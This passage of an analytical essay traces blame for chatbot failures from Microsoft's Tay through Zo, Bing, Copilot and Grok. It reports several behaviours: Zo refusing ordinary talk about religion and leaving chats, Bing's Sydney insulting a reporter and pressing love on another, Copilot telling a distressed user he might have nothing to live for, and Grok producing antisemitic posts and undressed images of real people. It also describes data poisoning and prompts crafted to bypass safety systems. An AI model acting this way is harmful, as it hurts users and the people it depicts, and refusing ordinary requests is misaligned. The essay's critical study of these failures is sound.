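More stories in the sample described an organised attack than described Tay as a mirror of humanity. The most common explanation was therefore close to Microsoft's own and rather different from the one in Wired's headline.

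Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues noticed that the press coverage resembled Microsoft's account and thought the press had served the company's interests by adopting it. About 12 of the stories repeated remarks by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's developer conference, most often that Microsoft wanted to build technology that gets the best of humanity and not the worst. The press may have been too trusting, though it also had little other material to report.

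Stories that treated Tay as the injured party, sometimes as a "baby robot", were more than twice as common as stories that named the people it had insulted. Readers could easily have come away feeling sorry for the software. This framing also helps to explain why the coverage focused so heavily on users, since portraying Tay as an innocent young victim implied that someone had led it astray.

Scherer had found that most of the articles behind his headlines stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the trouble. The 17% figure doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two counts measured different things. A reporter can blame trolls and still remark that Microsoft was naive, and the coders could reasonably have counted that story as blaming the trolls.

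The sample has serious limits. It has only 56 stories, so a single story moves any of the percentages by almost two points. The researchers chose the general newspapers from a ranking of the most-read sites in Spain, and kept only those that had published at least two stories wholly about Tay. They then added English-language sites that were well known in Spain, so the sample can't represent the American press. They give the period as April to November 2016, although Tay's launch, its withdrawal and Lee's apology all fell in March. Either the stated dates are wrong or the sample leaves out the first week, when Wired published its article. Wired is one of the 13 sites, but the researchers report no results by outlet, so the figures don't show whom its stories blamed or whether "It's Your Fault" was one of them.

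### Responsible and accountable

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues also argued that all the contributors to Tay's posts share responsibility for them: the developers, the people who decided how and where Tay would learn, the users who talked to it, and even the setting. But only those who designed Tay and put it on Twitter are accountable, meaning that they owe other people an explanation and a justification of what they did. Accountability includes blame or punishment for past actions as well as duties to prevent a repeat.

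Under this scheme, users are accountable for what they wrote to Tay, whether as an attack or a joke, but not for what Tay wrote. Someone who told Tay to repeat a slur is answerable for typing it, and Microsoft for building an account that would publish it to strangers. The scheme deals with such commands better than the argument over whether Tay was a tool, because it doesn't require choosing between the user and the company.

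The scheme faces an objection that the researchers themselves describe. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that if the operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, nobody can fairly hold them responsible for it. He called this a "responsibility gap". Matthias starts from the same fact as Wolf and colleagues, that learning software is unpredictable, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He judges the machine's particular act, which its makers did not choose and could not foresee, while Wolf and colleagues judge the makers' decision to release it, knowing that they could not foresee what would follow.

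The second approach seems right for Tay. Microsoft was under no pressure to release an entertainment bot to all of Twitter in one day, and it could have started with a few hundred volunteers. Matthias's objection would be stronger if the software were doing something people urgently needed, or if its makers had already taken every reasonable precaution.

Microsoft's apology was incomplete by the standard that Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues set. Lee never identified the vulnerability, so the public did not receive the explanation that accountability requires. Journalists rarely raised this. About a third of the stories in the sample gave Tay's disconnection and Microsoft's apologies as the consequence of the affair, as if that had closed the matter.

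### What kind of mirror

*The Perfect Tweetstorm*, an essay New America published in April 2019, cites Davey Alba's Wired article among its sources for the view that technology is neutral and that Tay simply reflected society. Another source for the same sentence is Neff and Nagy's article, which reported that view and rejected it, so the citation does not prove that Alba held it. The essay cites the Wired article again where it mentions that XiaoIce operated in a country with less freedom of speech, so the article may well have contained more than its headline suggests.

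New America agreed that Tay was "a mirror of sorts" but argued that, as with any mirror, "the image is profoundly mediated". Microsoft's choice of data, software that looked for associations between words, and users' attempts to steer Tay all shaped what it posted. The essay cites the Holocaust reply as an example, arguing that the tweet was antisemitic but that headlines calling Tay a neo-Nazi wrongly credited it with a coherent ideology.

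The essay's better argument is that accuracy would not have excused Tay's tweets anyway. A program that learns from past writing can reproduce the patterns in it, but it cannot determine whether those patterns should be repeated. Tay joined in the harassment of Anita Sarkeesian, a critic of sexism in video games, much as people on Twitter had done before. Even if Tay had imitated them perfectly, Microsoft would still have added one more account, with a large following, to those already harassing her.

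It would be easier to judge whom Tay reflected, and how faithfully, if Microsoft had released the chatbot's training data or at least let an outside organisation examine it. New America recommended this for machine learning generally, but warned that people can sometimes work out who wrote the messages in an anonymised collection.

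## How the argument returned with later chatbots, 2016 to 2026

Microsoft released another English-language chatbot, Zo, in December 2016, about nine months after it withdrew Tay. Zo also had the persona of a teenage girl, but Microsoft launched it on a single messaging app, Kik, rather than on Twitter. Fortune (2016) found it unclear why the company had chosen only one app. A likely reason is that an offensive reply in a private chat would reach only one person. Microsoft later made Zo available on other services, including Twitter.

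### Zo's forbidden subjects

Microsoft steered Zo away from contentious subjects from the start, as the headline of BloombergQuint's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* indicates. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* gives examples from a writer who had chatted with Zo for over a year. When she typed "I get bullied sometimes", Zo sent sympathy and asked what had happened. When she added "for being Muslim", Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It similarly dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah, but not a mention of church on Sunday. If she kept pressing, Zo left the conversation.

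MIT Technology Review had suggested nearly the same check on users' messages for Tay. But a list of words cannot distinguish a troll's message from one by a girl who is nervous about her first bar mitzvah, and a bot for teenagers will receive many messages like hers. A Microsoft spokesperson told Quartz that the company used "checks and balances to protect [Zo] from exploitation". Microsoft's fear of hostile users had made Zo worse for ordinary ones, particularly Muslims and Jews, whom Tay had also insulted.

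The restrictions didn't keep Zo out of trouble either. When a BuzzFeed News reporter asked it about healthcare in 2017, Zo replied in its fourth message that the Quran was "very violent". Such a filter would find nothing to block in a question about healthcare, just as the conversation about pop music gave no warning of Tay's line about Taylor Swift.

Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. The bot shared Tay's "technological backbone", though Microsoft called Zo's version more evolved, and it drew its personality from public conversations and some private chats. A bot closely related to Tay had therefore made an offensive remark with hardly any prompting and no apparent coordinated attack. This makes it more plausible, though it does not prove, that some of Tay's remarks came from data Microsoft had already collected. Microsoft said it objected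 to Zo's replies because they would not encourage people to keep chatting. It kept Zo running until 2019.

### Nadella and the "corpus attack"

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke about Tay several times after the apology. Days after the launch, he set out principles for bots, including that they should be "trustworthy". Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards* reported that Tay had not met them. According to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, the company had few internal processes for governing such technology until then.

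In September 2016 Nadella told Quartz that Tay had suffered a "corpus attack", in which people pollute the body of text that a system learns from. He compared it to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it fails, and said developers must build AI to withstand corpus attacks just as they build software to withstand denial-of-service attacks. He also called Tay a prototype and complained that the media no longer distinguished prototypes from released products. That is a weak excuse, because Microsoft had invited everyone on Twitter to use Tay. Nadella partly conceded this when he wondered aloud whether a company should try a bot on some other body of text first "and watch".

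A year later, at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, Nadella went further. "We have to take accountability," he said, according to Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. He put foreseeing attacks first, but he also described making AI behave properly as the company's job more broadly. Peter Lee had accepted responsibility only for missing one kind of attack. The responsibility Nadella described would also cover Zo's remark about the Quran, which Zo made without being attacked. He still did not explain how Tay had produced its posts.

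His idea of a corpus attack became the standard account among security specialists. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry names 4chan users as the actor, Tay as the target and Microsoft as the reporter. Microsoft, the supposed victim, had worked with MITRE on an earlier version of the catalogue. The label has lasted, and the Israeli security institute INSS (2026) puts Tay first in a list of prominent real-world cases of data poisoning.

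MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines data poisoning as modifying the data that a model uses, or the labels on that data. The term fits if Tay stored abuse from some users and repeated it to others. The catalogue entry states this as fact, though it is the part of the story with the least evidence. The term does not fit a tweet that Tay copied on command, unless the copied text also went into Tay's data and came out again later. Nor does it fit a reply that was in the data before the launch.

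The label also makes Microsoft the injured party, whereas the AI Incident Database lists Microsoft as the developer and deployer and Twitter users as the people harmed. Still, a security catalogue exists to help defenders, and engineers who read about an attack there will ask what the owner should have done to prevent it. If Tay was poisoned, Microsoft had left out a step that at least one competitor considered routine. Lauren Kunze, who ran the chatbot company Pandorabots, told Quartz that its bots could remember details within a conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything they kept for use with everyone. She said 4chan users had organised several attempts to corrupt its bot Mitsuku and had failed.

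### What users can change in a language model

The chatbots in the later disputes run on large language models, which work differently from how people supposed Tay worked. A developer trains such a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve the predictions. Further training shapes how it answers people. The developer then releases the model with those numbers fixed.

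When someone writes to the chatbot, the software assembles one long text for the model. The text starts with standing instructions from the company, called the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far. It may also include material the software has just looked up, such as web pages or social media posts. The model then computes a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. None of this alters the model's numbers, and the next user starts afresh with the same model.

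News reports often left unclear how later chatbots learned from their users. A 2023 NPR story on the website of the Boston broadcaster GBH said that the more people use such tools, "the more refined the outputs become". That can happen only if the company collects the conversations and trains a later version on them. Some chatbots also keep notes about an individual user. Neither process lets a crowd change a model for everyone else in an afternoon, as the public supposedly did with Tay.

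A person who coaxes one of these chatbots into an insult has therefore supplied part of the text it is continuing, but has not taught it anything lasting. This resembles the "repeat after me" command more than data poisoning, except that the model composes the words itself. People can still call such a chatbot a mirror of the internet, because its training data comes largely from there. In the NPR story, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought Bing's outbursts suggested that the data included some dark corners of the internet. But the company chooses that data, and a user who types a question has no control over it.

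### Bing and Copilot, 2023 and 2024

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) partly credited the Tay disaster for Microsoft's lead over Google. Within days the new chatbot was in the news for its own behaviour. It called Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, short, ugly and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it was called Sydney, that it loved him, and that he did not really love his spouse.

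Microsoft did not accuse anyone of an attack this time. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected people to hold hours-long conversations that turned personal. This explanation is technically reasonable, because as a chat gets longer, the company's instructions make up less of the text the model is continuing and the model's own earlier replies make up more, so a strange tone can reinforce itself. Microsoft soon capped the number of consecutive questions, which suggests that it believed this explanation.

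The length of the conversations explains how they went wrong but doesn't make the users responsible. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, and the chatbot gave him sensible advice before going back to declaring its love. Microsoft could also have foreseen long conversations. A single tester could have held one in an afternoon, and during earlier trials people had complained on Microsoft's support forum about the bot's behaviour.

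Mehdi also said that the bad cases were "literally a handful" among a million testers. If long chats were the cause, the relevant figure is instead the share of long, personal conversations that went bad, which Mehdi did not give.

He defended the release much as Lee had defended Tay's, arguing that a laboratory can reveal only so much and that a company has to test with customers. Narayanan partly agreed, saying that a company trying to anticipate every interaction might take so long that a competitor would undercut it, and that nobody knows exactly where to draw the line. But he thought Microsoft was clearly on the wrong side of it, and called this "not a responsible way to release a product" to so many people. His complaint resembles what Wolf and colleagues had written about the burden of care, though Bing's model was not learning from its users as it ran.

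A year later Microsoft blamed users more directly. By then it had renamed the chatbot Copilot, and Davalos and Bass (2024) described several of its disturbing replies in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*. One user, who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder, asked Copilot to leave out emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot kept adding them, then wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should "end it all". Copilot told him that he had a lot to live for, then suggested that perhaps he did not.

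Microsoft investigated and said the behaviour was limited to a few prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". The company added that nobody would encounter it "when using the service as intended". Fraser denied this, saying there had been nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about what he did.

Prompts of the kind Microsoft described exist. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote a book on attacks against machine learning, told Davalos and Bass that a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a bomb but give the recipe in a story. The request about emojis may also have been a test, since it reads as though someone wanted to see what happened when Copilot broke the rule. Microsoft's explanation fits Fraser's case much less well. He may have been curious, but a person in real distress could type the same question without trying to trick the chatbot. A company that offers a chatbot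 to the general public has to count that as ordinary use.

Another difference is that Tay's posts insulted people who had never written to it, while Bing and Copilot directed their worst replies at the users whose conduct was blamed for them.

### Grok, 2025 and 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people in public on X, formerly Twitter, so its failures look more like Tay's. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* noted that a few days earlier Musk had promoted an update that would "significantly" improve its answers.

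Musk's first explanation pointed to the users. On 9 July he wrote, in a post that PolitiFact quotes, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This is partly an admission of fault, because a company decides how compliant to make its chatbot, but it also implies that somebody had been manipulating Grok.

xAI's apology at the end of that week described something else. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) prints most of it. The company traced the trouble to an update in the code that feeds the chatbot, which for 16 hours, by coincidence about as long as Tay's run, had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", extremist ones included. xAI said the language model underneath was not the cause. It also admitted that Grok had received instructions it should not have had. One of them, in the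 text that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

This case comes closest of the later ones to the mirror reading. If xAI's account is right, people on X had written extremist posts and Grok's output followed them. But many of those people may not have been addressing Grok. xAI's software fed their posts to the model, and xAI's instructions encouraged it to be offensive. The company's explanation therefore supports the design reading better than Musk's does. It is also convenient for xAI, because it attributes the output to old code the company had since removed rather than to the model, its main product.

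Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* had reassured readers that system prompts constrain Grok, whereas Tay learned directly from Twitter users. The difference is real, but the reassurance was misplaced because a system prompt constrains a chatbot only as well as its author writes it, and in July 2025 Grok's prompt was part of the problem.

Users had a much larger part in the next case, which began in late December 2025. People on X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women to make them appear undressed, and it did. Some of the images sexualised children. A legal scholar's article in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) put the output at thousands of sexualised images an hour. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) linked the surge to a new picture-editing feature.

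On 3 January Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety account followed with a similar warning. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that X had not apologised for what Grok could do or announced any change to it. Grok's account had posted about "lapses in safeguards" the day before Musk's warning, but ABC 17 News reported that it did so in response to user prompts. The post was therefore a chatbot's reply rather than a statement by the company, even though xAI's apology in July had appeared on the same account.

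X was right that these users had done wrong, because they had asked for the images rather than coming across them by accident or arriving at them gradually over a long conversation. Alex Champandard's comparison with Photoshop, which Joanna Bryson had rejected for Tay, is most persuasive here. Yet Grok made each picture and published many of them from its own account, and the people in the photographs had no say in this.

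X changed course within two weeks. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that on 14 January it announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing images of real people. These restrictions, which only the company could impose, targeted the feature that produced the images. Punishing users would have dealt with the images one account at a time, after the harm was done.
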